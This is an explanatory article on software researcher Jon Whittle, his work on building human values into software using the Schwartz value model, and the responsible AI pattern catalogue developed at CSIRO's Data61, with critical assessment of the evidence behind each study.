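# Jon Whittle, CSIRO's Data61 and human values in software

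## Who Jon Whittle is and what he means by human values in software

Jon Whittle is a software engineering researcher who directed Data61, the digital research unit of Australia's national science agency CSIRO, from July 2020 to November 2025. Before that he was dean of information technology at Monash University in Melbourne, where he led research on building human values into software. He uses "human values" to mean the things people consider important in life, including pleasure and wealth as well as privacy and fairness, without judging them morally. Whittle argues that software engineers have no systematic way of dealing with most of these values, and that this harms people and companies.

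### Career

Whittle told CSIRO's interviewer, Donnellan (2020), that he started in AI during one of its slumps. He worked on automated theorem proving, writing programs that search for mathematical proofs. He then spent six years at NASA, until 2005, applying AI to space software engineering. He was a senior research scientist and technology area lead at the Ames Research Center, according to ZDNet's *CSIRO names Jon Whittle as Data61's new boss*. Later he headed the computing school at Lancaster University in England, where he won $10 million in five years for research on digital solutions to social problems, according to Monash University's *Monash recruits UK innovator to leadership role*. Monash appointed him dean from May 2017. He took over Data61 on 27 July 2020 and left on 14 November 2025, during a period of job cuts reported by Information Age. He is now a professorial fellow at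 Melbourne Business School, where he teaches managers about AI.

CSIRO, the Commonwealth Scientific and Industrial Research Organisation, is a federal government agency with more than 6,000 staff. Its staff union traces Data61's origin to NICTA, a national research centre for information technology (CSIRO Staff Association, *CSIRO pulls the plug on Data61 with Manufacturing amalgamation*, 2026). In May 2014 the government announced that it would stop funding NICTA, and in August 2015 NICTA and CSIRO confirmed that NICTA would merge with CSIRO's digital researchers. The merger took about another year. Whittle's author profile at The Conversation says Data61 has around 1,000 staff and affiliates, working on AI and data science for industry and government. His predecessor, the technology entrepreneur Adrian Turner, had the title of chief executive and a seat on CSIRO's executive team. Whittle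 had neither, and Riley, in *Data61's Whittle marks a change in focus*, took this as a sign that CSIRO was softening its push for commercial results. CSIRO (2026) announced that it would combine Data61 with its manufacturing unit and phase out the Data61 name.

### The argument of 2019

Whittle, Ferrario and colleagues (2019) make Whittle's case most fully in *A Case for Human Values in Software Engineering*. They grant that engineers know how to handle business value and what they call technical values, such as security and performance. But they find no systematic methods to "define, refine, and monitor" the wider set of values, which includes diversity, integrity and a sense of belonging, from the first specification to the last update.

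Security has such methods. A team can write down that only the account holder may read a record, break this into access rules, test the rules, pay someone to attack the system and log any breach after release. A team that wanted its software to be compassionate would have no comparable routine. It might list *integrity* or *compassion* on a slide at the start of the project but never implement either in the code. Whittle's group had already named the obstacles in a research roadmap, *Operationalizing human values in software* (2018): values are hard to define in a form that engineers can use, design decisions mostly ignore them, and it is hard to measure whether a finished program respects them. The group uses "operationalise" to mean overcoming these obstacles in a way that someone can verify.

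Whittle and colleagues open with Volkswagen, their example of a deliberate breach. The company's diesel cars carried software that recognised an official emissions test and cut pollution only while the test ran. One of Volkswagen's declared values was "responsible thinking". By their account, the affair led to the chief executive's resignation, a 30% fall in the share price and a 25% fall in sales within a year. The case is good evidence that software can violate a company's declared values and that exposure is expensive, but it is weak evidence of a gap in engineering methods. The people who ordered the software knew what they wanted, emissions law already forbade it, and a technique for documenting values would have given them no reason to want something else.

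Airfares during Hurricane Irma, in September 2017, are a better example. After an evacuation order, pricing systems that respond to supply and demand raised ticket prices sixfold, according to *A Study on the Prevalence of Human Values in Software Engineering Publications* (Perera, Hussain and colleagues, 2020), a later paper from Whittle's group. This could have happened without anyone intending harm. The software worked as designed, but it had no "ethics valves", a phrase Whittle and colleagues take from a New York Times article. The case illustrates what happens when nobody writes a value down, but it does not establish that writing it down would have helped. An airline with compassion among its requirements would still have had to give up revenue and decide what counts as an emergency and how high a fare may go. Perera and colleagues write that the surge "arguably" came from too little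 thought for compassion in the design. Whittle and colleagues relied on the newspaper's account and did not examine the pricing software.

Two more of their cases concern racial bias, in Amazon's choice of US postcodes for free same-day delivery and in the scores that US courts use to predict reoffending. They cite both from a 2017 paper by Sainyam Galhotra, Yuriy Brun and Alexandra Meliou on a way to test software for discrimination, so engineers already had the beginnings of a method for fairness. Perera and colleagues later made a similar concession. They counted privacy, accessibility and security as well embedded in engineering practice, and named integrity, compassion and social justice as the neglected values. The claim still holds for the breadth of human values, and the group went on to test it by counting how many research papers dealt with each value.

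Whittle and colleagues mostly want to extend tools that engineers already use. A project would begin with a values portrait, a short structured text describing what a value means to the people in that project, and would derive requirements from it. Design patterns, the reusable solutions that programmers share, would carry notes on which values they help or harm. Other tools would warn programmers when a change breaks a value, and metrics would track values from one release to the next. They also imagine a public register of values breaches, modelled on existing registers of security flaws, and "values assurance cases" that a company could use to show a regulator its evidence. Almost none of this existed in 2019. Their experience came from small projects with charities, including one with autistic adults and one with homeless people, and they described the research as exploratory.

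### The Schwartz model

Whittle turned to social psychology for a list of human values. Shalom Schwartz, a psychologist at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, defines values as desirable goals that hold across situations, vary in importance and serve as guiding principles in people's lives. In *Basic Human Values*, he derives ten broad values from three requirements of human existence: the biological needs of individuals, the need for people to coordinate with each other, and the survival of groups. Conformity, for instance, follows from the needs for coordination and group survival, since a group will not last if its members act on every impulse that might hurt the others.

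Each broad value covers several narrower ones. Whittle's group call the ten "value categories" and the narrower ones "values", of which they count 58.

| Category | Central goal | Some of its values |
|---|---|---|
| Self-direction | Independent thought and action | Freedom, creativity, choosing one's own goals |
| Universalism | The welfare of all people and of nature | Equality, social justice, protecting the environment |
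| Benevolence | The welfare of people one is close to | Helpfulness, honesty, loyalty |
| Tradition | Respect for the customs of one's culture or religion | Humility, devoutness |
| Conformity | Restraint of impulses that would upset others or break norms | Obedience, politeness, self-discipline |
| Security | Safety and stability of society, relationships and self | Family security, social order |
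| Power | Status, and control over people and resources | Wealth, authority |
| Achievement | Success by social standards | Ambition, capability |
| Hedonism | Pleasure for oneself | Pleasure, enjoying life |
| Stimulation | Excitement and novelty | Daring, a varied life |

The rows form a circle, so stimulation, in the bottom row, is next to self-direction, in the top row. Tradition and conformity share one wedge, with tradition on the outer edge. Neighbouring categories reflect similar motives, and the further apart two categories are, the more their motives conflict. Schwartz summarises the circle as two oppositions: openness to change versus conservation, and concern for oneself versus concern for others.

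Freedom belongs to self-direction and obedience to conformity, and Schwartz's theory treats these two values as opposed. A single act can seldom serve both, because self-direction means choosing for oneself and conformity means deferring to what others expect. Whatever makes one more important to people should therefore tend to make the other less important. Schwartz finds this pattern in survey data from about 35,000 people in 20 European countries, where years of education correlate modestly, at 0.19 with self-direction and −0.22 with conformity. He also cites research in which people whose jobs gave them freedom of choice came to value self-direction more and conformity less.

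Suppose a warehouse orders a program to manage shifts. Staff who care about freedom want to pick and swap their own shifts, while managers who care about obedience want people to work the roster as issued. A designer who knows the circle would expect this conflict before writing any code. Schwartz (2022) notes that people pursue competing values in different acts and at different times, though not in a single act. This suggests a compromise in which the program could leave weekend shifts open to swaps and fix the weekday ones. But she couldn't use the circle to decide which side should win, or to predict a conflict between two workers who both value freedom and both want Christmas off, since their values don't differ.

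The evidence for the circle is broad. *A Proposal for Measuring Value Orientations across Nations* (Schwartz, 2023) reports the same structure in samples totalling more than 64,000 people from 67 nations, though most of the samples consisted of schoolteachers or university students. There is also some evidence from behaviour. In a laboratory game with 90 students in Israel, 87% of those who ranked benevolence high and power low chose to share money generously, against 35–43% in every other group. None of this research is about software, however. Whittle's group draw their own analogy between how people rank their values and how requirements conflict in a program.

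The narrower values are less well supported than the ten categories. Schwartz's original questionnaire had 56 items and the revised one had 57, after he dropped one and added two, so 58 may be a count of every item in either version. Only 46 of them had nearly the same meaning across cultures, and he uses those to score the categories. Privacy is not among the 46. The chart that Whittle's group use puts privacy under self-direction. Perera, Mougouei and colleagues (2019), in *A Study on the Prevalence of Human Values in Software Engineering Publications*, the preprint of the 2020 paper, report that people sorting research papers by value kept placing privacy under security, where software engineers would expect to find it. The group allowed this and kept the model.

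### Ethics, corporate values and business value

Whittle and colleagues define ethics as the moral expectations that a society agrees on. Values may be good or bad, and wealth is as valid a value as social justice. The software engineer Grady Booch told a conference in 2015 that every line of code has a moral and ethical implication. Whittle and colleagues admired the sentiment but preferred to say that every line has "a values implication".

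The distinction is useful in practice because a team can ask its users what matters to them without first settling what ought to matter. It also weakens the examples. The airlines' pricing software served wealth very well during Hurricane Irma, and wealth is on Schwartz's list. Anyone who calls the result a failure must believe that compassion should outrank wealth in an evacuation, a moral judgement that cannot be derived from the Schwartz model. Whittle did not always keep the two ideas separate. He told Donnellan in 2020 that he was interested in how to "engineer values and ethics into software products".

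Corporate values are the principles that a company publishes about itself. A 2015 study by the consultancy Maitland, which Whittle and colleagues cite, found that 83 of the 100 companies in Britain's FTSE 100 share index had a clear set. Volkswagen also had a set of corporate values. Human values in Whittle's sense, by contrast, belong to everyone a program affects, and a team has to find out what they are by asking.

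In agile methods, a team builds software in short cycles and checks each result with the customer. Some members of the team are responsible for asking whether the work delivers "business value", meaning economic benefit. Whittle and colleagues borrowed this arrangement by giving one member of an agile team the role of "critical friend", who objects when a design decision threatens one of the human values the project has agreed on.

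### The debt to value-sensitive design

Whittle and colleagues acknowledge that researchers in information systems and human-computer interaction have studied values in design since the late 1980s. The main body of work is value-sensitive design. Batya Friedman, Peter Kahn and Alan Borning set out its theory and methods in a 2002 University of Washington report. Its practitioners adapt familiar research methods. They interview the people a system will affect about their values, observe them, hold focus groups on what a value might mean, and use the findings to manage conflicts and guide the broad design. A related school, values in design, encourages engineers to look for and call out designs that conflict with people's values.

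Whittle and colleagues say that so little of this reached software engineers in thirty years because the methods come from social science and stop at the level of broad design. Engineers work with design patterns, penetration tests and refactoring (reworking code without changing what it does), and nobody had translated the ideas into those terms. This is plausible, but they offer it as an observation, without a survey of engineers to support it. The facts would fit equally well with another explanation, that employers pay for security and performance because customers and regulators demand them, while few had demanded compassion. If that is the main reason, better techniques will not be enough. Whittle and colleagues partly allow for this when they write that new laws may eventually force a change.

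Others had begun the translation before Whittle's group at Monash. Perera and colleagues list several attempts, which they call isolated. One was *Values-first software engineering* (2016), a Lancaster project led by Maria Angela Ferrario, who became Whittle's co-author in 2019. Its premise was that stubborn social problems result from economic, technical and political choices, and that values guide those choices. Ferrario later returned to the subject in a paper with Emily Winter, which Wilson reviewed in *Applying Human Values Theory to Software Evolution* (2023). Ferrario and Winter still listed eliciting values systematically and measuring them over time as unsolved problems. These were two of the tasks for which Whittle had wanted methods in 2019.

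## What the studies of human values in software did and found

Whittle and his co-authors studied human values in software by building software with charities, counting research papers, searching app reviews for complaints, and interviewing people who develop software in large organisations. The charity projects were the only studies in which anyone used the group's methods to build something.

### Clasp and Patchworks

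The methods in the 2019 article came out of three projects with non-profit organisations, and Whittle and colleagues describe two of them. In each project, researchers, software engineers and the people who would use the software spent nine months building one system together. The researchers interviewed participants, watched them at work, ran workshops and surveys, and tried out the system with users.

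The Clasp team designed an anxiety tracker with about fifty autistic adults, their carers and their relatives. Autistic people often calm themselves by stimming, which means repeating a movement, such as pulling on a bracelet or feeling a soft material. The team wanted to make a digital stimming object that recorded when its owner used it. Combined with location data and diary entries, the record would show what made a person anxious and whether attempts to help were working.

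A values portrait takes three steps. First, participants discuss Schwartz's list and choose the values that matter to them, in their own words if they prefer. In Clasp, one of these was reputation. Next, the team writes down what each value means to these participants. For reputation, this was "it won't embarrass me". The autistic adults wanted to share information about their anxiety but were afraid to do so on social media. Finally, the team derives requirements from the portrait. The Clasp team ruled out the well-known social networks and chose Diaspora, which lets users take an invented name and keeps data on independently run servers.

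The team also included the value behind a requirement in its text. For example, after requiring that users be able to view and change the data Clasp collected about them, the team added, "Why? To support the value of feeling in control when reacting to stress." A programmer who later considered dropping the editing screen to save time could see from this line what users would lose.

The group made the critical friend responsible for defending values, because writing them down does not ensure that anyone will defend them. Whittle and colleagues report that the critical friend's objections started discussions and sometimes changed decisions, but they do not say which decisions or how many.

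Patchworks, a project with homeless people and a local charity, ran into a conflict of values. The homeless participants needed current information about services such as temporary accommodation and health care, but public computers did not give them enough access. The team designed a small device that people could use at stations in public places, day and night, to get up-to-date personal information. The developers wanted to make something new, the charity needed a website, and the homeless participants hoped for trust, respect and empowerment. The team went ahead with the device and put the charity in touch with a local web developer. This solution depended on finding someone outside the project to do the less interesting work. Whittle and colleagues accept that some conflicts have no solution, but give no rule for deciding whose values should prevail in those cases.

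The two projects show that a team can get from an abstract value to a design decision and record each step for others to check, but they don't show that the portrait was responsible for the result. Clasp's users were afraid of embarrassment on social media, and ordinary interviews might also have led another team to Diaspora. Whittle and colleagues call the portraits "effective" but don't measure their effect. They also chose projects whose participants already had clear ideas about their values. A bank with millions of customers would be a harder case, and the researchers say commercial software needs further research.

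### Counting research papers

Perera and colleagues tested the claim that software engineering neglects most human values. They examined 1,350 papers that two leading conferences and two leading journals published from 2015 to 2018. Seven raters, from PhD students to professors, classified the papers based on their titles, abstracts and keywords, with two raters for each paper.

In a trial run on 49 papers, almost every paper could pass as relevant to helpfulness, since a paper on testing, for instance, helps testers. The group therefore decided to count a paper only if its main aim was to define, measure or otherwise address a value. By this standard, 216 papers (16%) were directly relevant, 1,105 were not, and the raters could not agree on the other 29. They found no papers for 35 of Schwartz's 58 values. The most common individual value was helpfulness, with 38 papers, followed by privacy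 and protecting the environment. The most common category was security, with 80 papers.

The group measured agreement between raters with Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 when raters always agree and 0 when they agree no more often than they would by chance. Agreement was 0.92 on whether a paper was relevant, 0.87 on its category and 0.79 on the individual value. These scores are high, but the group calculated them after the raters had met to settle their differences, with a third rater joining when two could not agree. The scores therefore measure the disagreement that remained after these meetings, and are weak evidence of how often two people would independently classify an abstract the same way.

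In the preprint, Perera and colleagues report agreement on the category for 195 of the 216 relevant papers, but on the individual value for only 115. They also give an average of two papers per value, which matches 115 papers spread over 58 values. The finding that 35 values had no papers therefore seems to rest on those 115 papers. Some of the other 101 dealt with values in general, but some may have dealt with one of the 35.

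Rating papers by their abstracts can make the count too low or too high. An abstract may omit a value that the paper discusses at length. The raters also counted a technique for saving battery power in mobile apps as protecting the environment, although its designers may have cared only about batteries. The choice of venues affects the count too. The group left out specialist conferences on requirements and on human-computer interaction, where researchers who study values may prefer to publish. In the one conference track devoted to software in society, 29 of 36 papers were relevant.

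It is also unclear what share of papers would be enough. Most papers on a topic like faster code analysis have no reason to deal with human values. Perera and colleagues concede this and leave the right percentage open, but they argue that it should be above 16% because so many values had no papers. They insist that even mature love is relevant, since someone may want to build software that supports it. That is a reason to welcome a paper on mature love, but a value can matter greatly in life without needing its own engineering research. The count is decent evidence that leading researchers concentrated on a few values, but it doesn't show what working engineers did.

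Shahin, Hussain and colleagues (2021), in *Operationalizing Human Values in Software Engineering*, looked for methods instead. They found 51 studies, published up to 2020, that offered a way to build values into software. Most of the methods help with requirements and design, and few help with writing or testing code. Thirty-one capture values from users or other sources, while only 14 come with a software tool. These findings narrow the 2019 claim, because engineers had plenty of methods for finding out what users valued but much less help in checking whether the finished program respected those values.

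### Searching app reviews for violated values

Users sometimes do this checking themselves when they complain about an app. For *A First Look at Human Values-Violation in App Reviews*, Obie, Hussain and colleagues (2021) collected up to 2,000 recent reviews for each of 12 apps in the Google Play Store, including TikTok, Minecraft, Tripadvisor and two parking apps. They had 22,119 reviews after discarding those of one or two words.

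They wrote a program to find the complaints about values. For each of 50 Schwartz values, two of the researchers compiled a dictionary of synonyms and antonyms. They left out eight values, among them mature love and protecting the environment, because they could not find suitable keywords. The program assigned a value to a review if at least 5% of the review's words were in that value's dictionary. A second tool scored the review's mood from −1 to +1. If the score was below 0.05, meaning negative or neutral, the program recorded a violation.

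The 5% threshold was meant to prevent a single stray word from triggering a match, but one word is enough in a review of fewer than twenty words. Some of the examples that Obie and colleagues give are convincing, such as a driver's complaint, listed under honesty, that an app had charged for parking that never happened. Others are ordinary complaints that happen to contain a keyword. The curiosity examples include a user who could not "find" out how to delete notes, and the obedience examples include a player who reported a bug with "tamed" parrots.

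The program recorded 5,851 violations, which Obie and colleagues give as 26.5% of all reviews. This is its raw output, without any correction for mistakes. To measure the mistakes, two researchers labelled 709 reviews by hand and compared their labels with the program's. Its precision was 0.69, so 69% of the violations it reported were real. Its recall was 0.83, so it found 83% of the real ones. These two figures allow a rough correction:

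- 69% of 5,851 is about 4,040 real violations found.
- If those are 83% of all real violations, the total is about 4,860.
- That is 22% of 22,119 reviews, or in one line, 0.265 × 0.69 / 0.83 ≈ 0.22.

The correction assumes that the program was as accurate on the whole collection as on the 709 labelled reviews. Even if it was, the share of reviews with at least one violation may be lower than 22%. The program could assign several values to one review, and 5,851 is the sum of the violations in all ten categories, so a review with two violations counts twice.

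Obie and colleagues conclude that apps violated benevolence most often (35.3% of violations), followed by self-direction (25.6%), with tradition and conformity last at under 1% each. This ranking depends heavily on the dictionary. Helpfulness accounts for 1,667 violations, more than a quarter of the total, because people who dislike an app tend to call it unhelpful or useless. Schwartz's benevolence concerns the welfare of people one is close to, which has little to do with whether a parking app can find a car park. Helpfulness had also been a problem in the trial run of the publication count, where it fitted almost any paper.

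The study shows that app reviews contain complaints about honesty, privacy and control that a developer could act on. We can't estimate from it how many users have such complaints, because people who write reviews are not typical users and 12 apps are a small sample. The researchers recommend mining reviews only as a supplement to asking users before the software is built.

### Organisations with declared values

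For *How Can Human Values Be Addressed in Agile Methods?* (2021), Hussain, Shahin and colleagues spent twelve months with the IT unit of a large public organisation. The unit had about 500 staff and used the Scaled Agile Framework, a popular scheme for coordinating many small agile teams. The researchers interviewed 16 people, from a developer to the chief information officer, and spent about 45 hours observing four planning meetings, where 25 teams agreed on their work for the next few months. They asked the interviewees where human values could fit into the framework and sorted the answers into five kinds.

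| Kind of intervention | An example from the interviews |
|---|---|
| Artefacts, the documents a team works from | Add a value to a user story, the short description of what a user wants: to share the system with trusted advisers "so that I feel empowered" |
| Roles | Appoint a "values translator", who explains users' values in terms that developers understand |
| Ceremonies, the team's regular meetings | Put human values among the objectives that teams set at planning meetings |
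| Practices | Ask people who test the software whether it met their expectations about values, as well as whether it worked |
| Culture | Hire people whose values fit the organisation's, and explain those values to new staff |

Eleven interviewees suggested changing user stories, which is essentially the "why" line from Clasp in a format agile teams already use. They disagreed about other ideas. One analyst wanted to ask at every daily meeting how the day's work upheld the organisation's values, but a developer thought this would add too much overhead and that people would ignore it.

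Nobody tried these suggestions out. Hussain and colleagues conclude that the framework can incorporate human values "fairly easily", but interviews cannot establish that. Elsewhere in the paper, they warn that new hiring and training could be expensive. They chose the unit because it had written its values into a handbook and was keen to take part. They also sent the interviewees reading on Schwartz's theory and asked them to name places where values could go, and most people would suggest something if asked that.

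Their observations of the meetings are better evidence, because the researchers could see what teams discussed without prompting them. The teams talked about functions, deadlines and who depended on whom. Accessibility or reliability sometimes came up, but the researchers heard no explicit discussion of human values. The unit had a values handbook, so a company without one would probably do no better.

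Hussain, Perera and colleagues (2021) interviewed 31 practitioners at two organisations for *Human Values in Software Engineering* and found that an organisation's culture significantly affects how its staff deal with values in software. Both organisations had a strong values framework, so the study does not cover employers without one. Still, the finding fits the suspicion that better techniques will achieve little where an employer does not care about the result.

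### Objections to the Schwartz categories

All this work relies on the Schwartz model, and researchers outside the group have questioned whether any fixed list of values suits software. De Ninno, Inverardi and Belotti (2025) object in *Beyond Value Elicitation* that people often cannot state their values, that a value's meaning depends on its social and cultural setting, and that values change. They argue that people may discover what matters to them only when they face a difficult choice. If so, a designer who asks users to choose from a list of values will miss some of what matters to them.

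Whittle's group had itself run into some of these difficulties. *Towards a Human Values Dashboard for Software Development* (2021) reports that practitioners who were shown all 58 values did not understand some of them well. Perera and colleagues noted that sustainability, a common topic in software engineering, is not on the list, so their raters had to classify it as protecting the environment or unity with nature.

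In 2019, Whittle and colleagues thought a universal definition of each value was probably impossible and in any case undesirable. In their method, the Schwartz terms only start the discussion, and the portrait records what the participants mean. Clasp supports this approach. The team classed reputation under conservation, Schwartz's umbrella term for security, conformity and tradition, whereas Obie and colleagues put "preserving my public image" under power. Either label would have led to the same choice of network, since the design followed from the fear of embarrassment. But if the label made no difference, it is unclear what the model contributed beyond a list of prompts.

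The answer works for local meanings but not for values that people cannot put into words, because a portrait depends on what participants say, and Whittle and colleagues had picked participants who could express their values. It also does not help with the publication count or the app review study, where the researchers used the categories to measure and could not ask an author or a reviewer what they meant.

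De Ninno and colleagues propose a different method, in which participants play themselves in a role-playing game with realistic moral decisions. A researcher guides the game and records their choices and reasons, and a customised version of ChatGPT turns the records into a written moral profile of each player. To check the profiles, the researchers had the model predict how the players would answer questions about new dilemmas and compared the predictions with the players' own answers. This is a stricter test than Whittle's group applied to values portraits, because it can show that a profile is wrong. However, it tests only whether the profile describes the person, and a team would still have to turn the profile into software.

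### Tests of the methods

None of these studies compared software that teams built with the methods against software that teams built without them. *The Impact of Considering Human Values during Requirements Engineering Activities* (2021) came closest among the studies by Whittle's group. It was a survey that gave practitioners a scenario and examined what changed when they considered values explicitly in early requirements work. Such a survey can show whether thinking about values changes what practitioners propose, but not whether teams could carry out the proposals within their budgets and deadlines or whether users would like the result.

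Ferrario and Winter's *Applying Human Values Theory to Software Engineering Practice* describes a month-long project with a commercial partner and 27 practitioners, which followed a pilot with 12. The practitioners used a sorting exercise to measure which values mattered to them. They also discussed values in an adapted version of the agile "retrospective", a meeting where a team reviews its recent work. Ferrario and Winter drew ten lessons for researchers and practitioners. A month is enough time to find out whether practitioners can use these tools, but not to follow a product through release and later updates.

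In a direct test, several teams would get the same brief, and half of them would use values portraits and a critical friend. The other half would spend the same amount of time on ordinary interviews with users, since any extra attention to users might improve the software. People who did not know which team had built which version would then judge the results. This would be expensive if each project took nine months, as Clasp and Patchworks did, but in a smaller test, researchers could give teams the decision that the Clasp team faced and count how many without a portrait still chose a network like Diaspora.

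## Responsible AI at Data61: the research and Whittle's public statements

At Data61, Whittle's colleagues took on the problem he had worked on at Monash, but they started from Australia's AI ethics principles instead of Schwartz's 58 values. The eight principles, which are voluntary and date from 2019, cover privacy and security, reliability and safety, transparency and explainability, fairness, contestability (people can challenge what a system does), accountability, human-centred values, and the wellbeing of people, society and the environment.

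The researchers and Whittle agreed that AI ethics principles are too general for engineers to act on. In *AI Ethics Principles in Practice*, Sanderson, Douglas and colleagues (2021) point out that fairness has several definitions and that no algorithm can satisfy them all at once, so a team must still choose one. In *Responsible AI Pattern Catalogue*, Lu, Zhu and colleagues (2022) write that principles alone leave practitioners with "nothing much beyond truisms". Whittle told a Sydney conference in 2023 that the principles were "quite difficult to operationalise into practice", according to InnovationAus' *Data61 puts AI ethics into practice*. His criticism also applied to Data61, which had released an ethics framework in 2019, the year before he arrived.

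### Interviews with CSIRO's own engineers

Between February and April 2021, Sanderson and colleagues interviewed 21 CSIRO scientists and engineers who worked with AI. Ten were mainly computer scientists, six worked on health and biosecurity, and five on land and water. More than half led a team or group. Each received a summary of the principles beforehand, chose the three or four most relevant to their work, and told three interviewers how they had dealt with those principles. The median interview took 37 minutes.

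Reliability and safety came up in 19 interviews, transparency and explainability in 18, privacy and security in 17, fairness in 10, and human-centred values in only 3. The interview format partly explains the low counts, which limits their support for Whittle's older claim that engineers neglect most human values. Participants could pick only three or four of the eight principles, and the average interview touched on fewer than five. The government also defines human-centred values narrowly, as respect for human rights, diversity and autonomy, whereas Whittle counts privacy and fairness as human values too. One participant's remark that "values are often implicit" supports his claim more directly.

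Some participants had good techniques for the principles they chose. For privacy, they mentioned federated learning, in which several institutions train a shared model without handing over their data. Others avoided the problem. One worked only on data that raised no privacy concerns, and another team checked its footage by hand to make sure no frame showed a person. Participants often only hoped that their work would improve wellbeing. A researcher who forecast grass yields felt good about the environmental benefit, but the project had no requirement that anyone could check.

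The participants also described conflicts between principles. Removing personal details from data protects privacy but can make a model less accurate. One medical team chose a model with slightly lower performance because it could explain the predictions to doctors. Another participant who used medical data restricted it as far as possible, for example to a single ethnic group, to make a pattern easier to find, and left until later the question of whether the pattern held for anyone else. *Towards Implementing Responsible AI* (Sanderson, Lu and colleagues, 2022), which analysed the same interviews, found that in many such cases developers favoured one principle without bringing stakeholders together to weigh the risks. It also found that teams tended to assess ethical risks once and then forget about them, although some AI systems keep learning after release.

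More detailed principles would not have solved every problem. Two participants were uneasy about uses such as facial recognition and technology with military applications, and one said this had "nothing to do with privacy, fairness, and all those issues". Several wanted guidance on where CSIRO should use AI at all. Participants disagreed about who is responsible once a client has an AI system. One thought its creators were as responsible as its users, while another said whether it worked in ten years was "not under our control".

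The interviews are good evidence that these problems occur, but not of how common they are. The participants volunteered or were recommended by colleagues, and CSIRO is an unusual employer because its scientists expect to publish their results and an ethics committee reviews its research on people. Commercial developers may have less support. The researchers relied on what participants said about their work and didn't check the systems they had built. Whittle was a co-author and also ran Data61, so any participants who worked there may have been less willing to criticise. Douglas, one of the interviewers, lists a third paper based on 21 interviews from the same project. Because all three papers come from one study, their agreement doesn't strengthen the evidence.

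### The pattern catalogue

The third paper proposed a first set of patterns, and Lu and colleagues then built a much larger collection from a literature review. They searched academic databases for work up to July 2022 and checked the first ten pages of Google results for material from companies and governments. They kept 205 academic items and 69 others. They named each recurring solution and described it in a standard form, with its drawbacks and known uses. For instance, several papers used federated learning to protect privacy, so "federated learner" became a pattern. The journal version, *Responsible AI Pattern Catalogue* (2024), appeared in ACM Computing Surveys.

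*Developing Responsible Chatbots for Financial Services* (2023) gives the total as 63 patterns in three groups.

| Group | Number | What the patterns are for | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governance | 24 | Rules and structures for an industry, an organisation or a team | Regulatory sandbox: a company tries out a product on a small scale, for a limited time, under relaxed rules |
| Process | 17 | Steps in developing and running the software | Verifiable ethical requirement: the team writes each requirement so that someone can check it |
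| Product | 22 | Parts that engineers build into the system | Ethical black box: a recorder, like the one in an aircraft, stores what the system sensed and decided |

CSIRO's *AI Mode Switcher* describes a product pattern that preserves people's autonomy by letting them turn an AI system on and off efficiently. It combines a switch, which CSIRO compares to a kill switch, with several safeguards. In critical situations, a human expert can approve or override the AI's decisions before the system carries them out. A guard keeps the AI from running outside the conditions its designers planned for. If a decision turns out to be bad, a fallback returns the system to its earlier state, and users can report complaints and near misses.

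CSIRO lists two drawbacks of a switch that turns the AI off. With the AI off, the system is only as good as its other components, and a system that has to react in real time may perform badly if someone uses the switch too often. The known uses are Tesla's Autopilot, Waymo's self-driving cars, and a Baidu minibus whose attendant can brake to take over. These examples show that companies build such switches, but not that people use them in time to prevent accidents.

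One of the CSIRO interviewees had raised a more serious difficulty. Drone regulations require a remote pilot who can disengage the automatic system at any time, but the pilot may flick the switch and get no response, for example if the communications link has failed. CSIRO does not list this among the pattern's drawbacks.

Lu and colleagues had not tested whether the patterns worked. They chose solutions that someone had proposed or used, and they write that they still plan to assess whether the catalogue is useful, usable and effective in industrial projects. *Developing Responsible Chatbots for Financial Services* applied the catalogue to a chatbot. Doing so can show that designers can fit the patterns into a product, but testing whether the patterns reduce harm would require comparing the chatbot with a similar one built without them.

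The catalogue uses some of Whittle's earlier research. One governance pattern, "customized agile process", adds ethics to a team's routines under the same five headings as the Monash group's agile case study. Lu and colleagues also list 40 responsible AI tools from Microsoft, Google, IBM, Meta and Amazon. In line with an older finding, most deal with privacy, security, fairness, reliability or explainability, and Lu and colleagues list none of them as serving human-centred values or wellbeing.

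The pattern for verifiable requirements could make this imbalance worse. It requires teams to revise or remove any ethical requirement that nobody can check. Lu and colleagues admit that some principles, such as human-centred values, are hard to validate with numbers. A team in a hurry could follow the pattern by deleting the values that Whittle had wanted engineers to take seriously. A values portrait would give the team an alternative.

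### The book and its authors

Lu and Zhu wrote *Responsible AI: Best Practices for Creating Trustworthy AI Systems* (2023) with Whittle and their colleague Xiwei Xu. After an introduction and a thought experiment about a robot called Robbie, the book presents the pattern catalogue, so its practical advice has the same untested basis.

Qinghua Lu led the research. Douglas calls her the project leader, and the book's publisher, InformIT, describes her on its *Jon Whittle* page as head of Data61's responsible AI science team. Liming Zhu directed the wider research programme on software and computational systems. On an undated CSIRO's Data61 page introducing the team, Zhu says its aims include putting Australia among the world's top five in responsible AI and making the field a competitive advantage for Australian industry. He also promoted the patterns in an opinion article, warning against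 treating responsible AI as "a one-off initiative", the habit that the interviews had revealed at CSIRO.

Whittle directed the unit, co-wrote the book and many of the papers, and explained the work to the public. In the list of papers on the website version of CSIRO's *Responsible AI Pattern Catalogue*, Lu is the first author of the main articles on patterns, Zhu is the second, and Whittle is usually fourth or last. Author order is only a rough guide to who did what, but here it matches the roles the team describes. The catalogue is not Whittle's, though his Monash research clearly influenced it.

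### Public statements from 2021 to 2023

In his 2021 opinion piece *On AI 'we can't compete on scale, only expertise'*, Whittle argued that Australia should pick the areas of AI where it already had knowledge. He named "the great outdoors", meaning farming, mining, fishing and environmental monitoring, along with quantum AI and ethical AI. Australia ranked fifth in the world for academic AI research but eleventh for AI innovation. He blamed fragmentation, because researchers worked separately and businesses did not know whom to approach. The government had just asked CSIRO to set up a National AI Centre to deal with this.

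The case for the outdoors is easy to follow, because Australia has reefs, mines and bushfires to work on, but the case for ethical AI is weaker. Lu and colleagues' review found that the five companies with the most tools for responsible AI were all very large and American, so scale seems to help there too. In interviews with Sanderson and colleagues a few months earlier, CSIRO's own engineers had said they lacked tools for addressing the principles.

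Whittle spoke at the Leading Innovation Summit in Sydney a few months after the release of ChatGPT. InnovationAus reports that he described an "arms race" between OpenAI, Microsoft, Google and others. He said that ChatGPT could reproduce the bias in its training data and that people without much expertise could now use it to write malicious code. The catalogue includes a pattern for preventing such misuse, in which the developer offers a model only as an online service and can therefore restrict what people do with it. This works only while nobody can download the model. In the same week as the summit, Elon Musk, Steve Wozniak and others called for a pause of at least six months in training the most powerful systems. InnovationAus mentions the call but reports no comment on it from Whittle.

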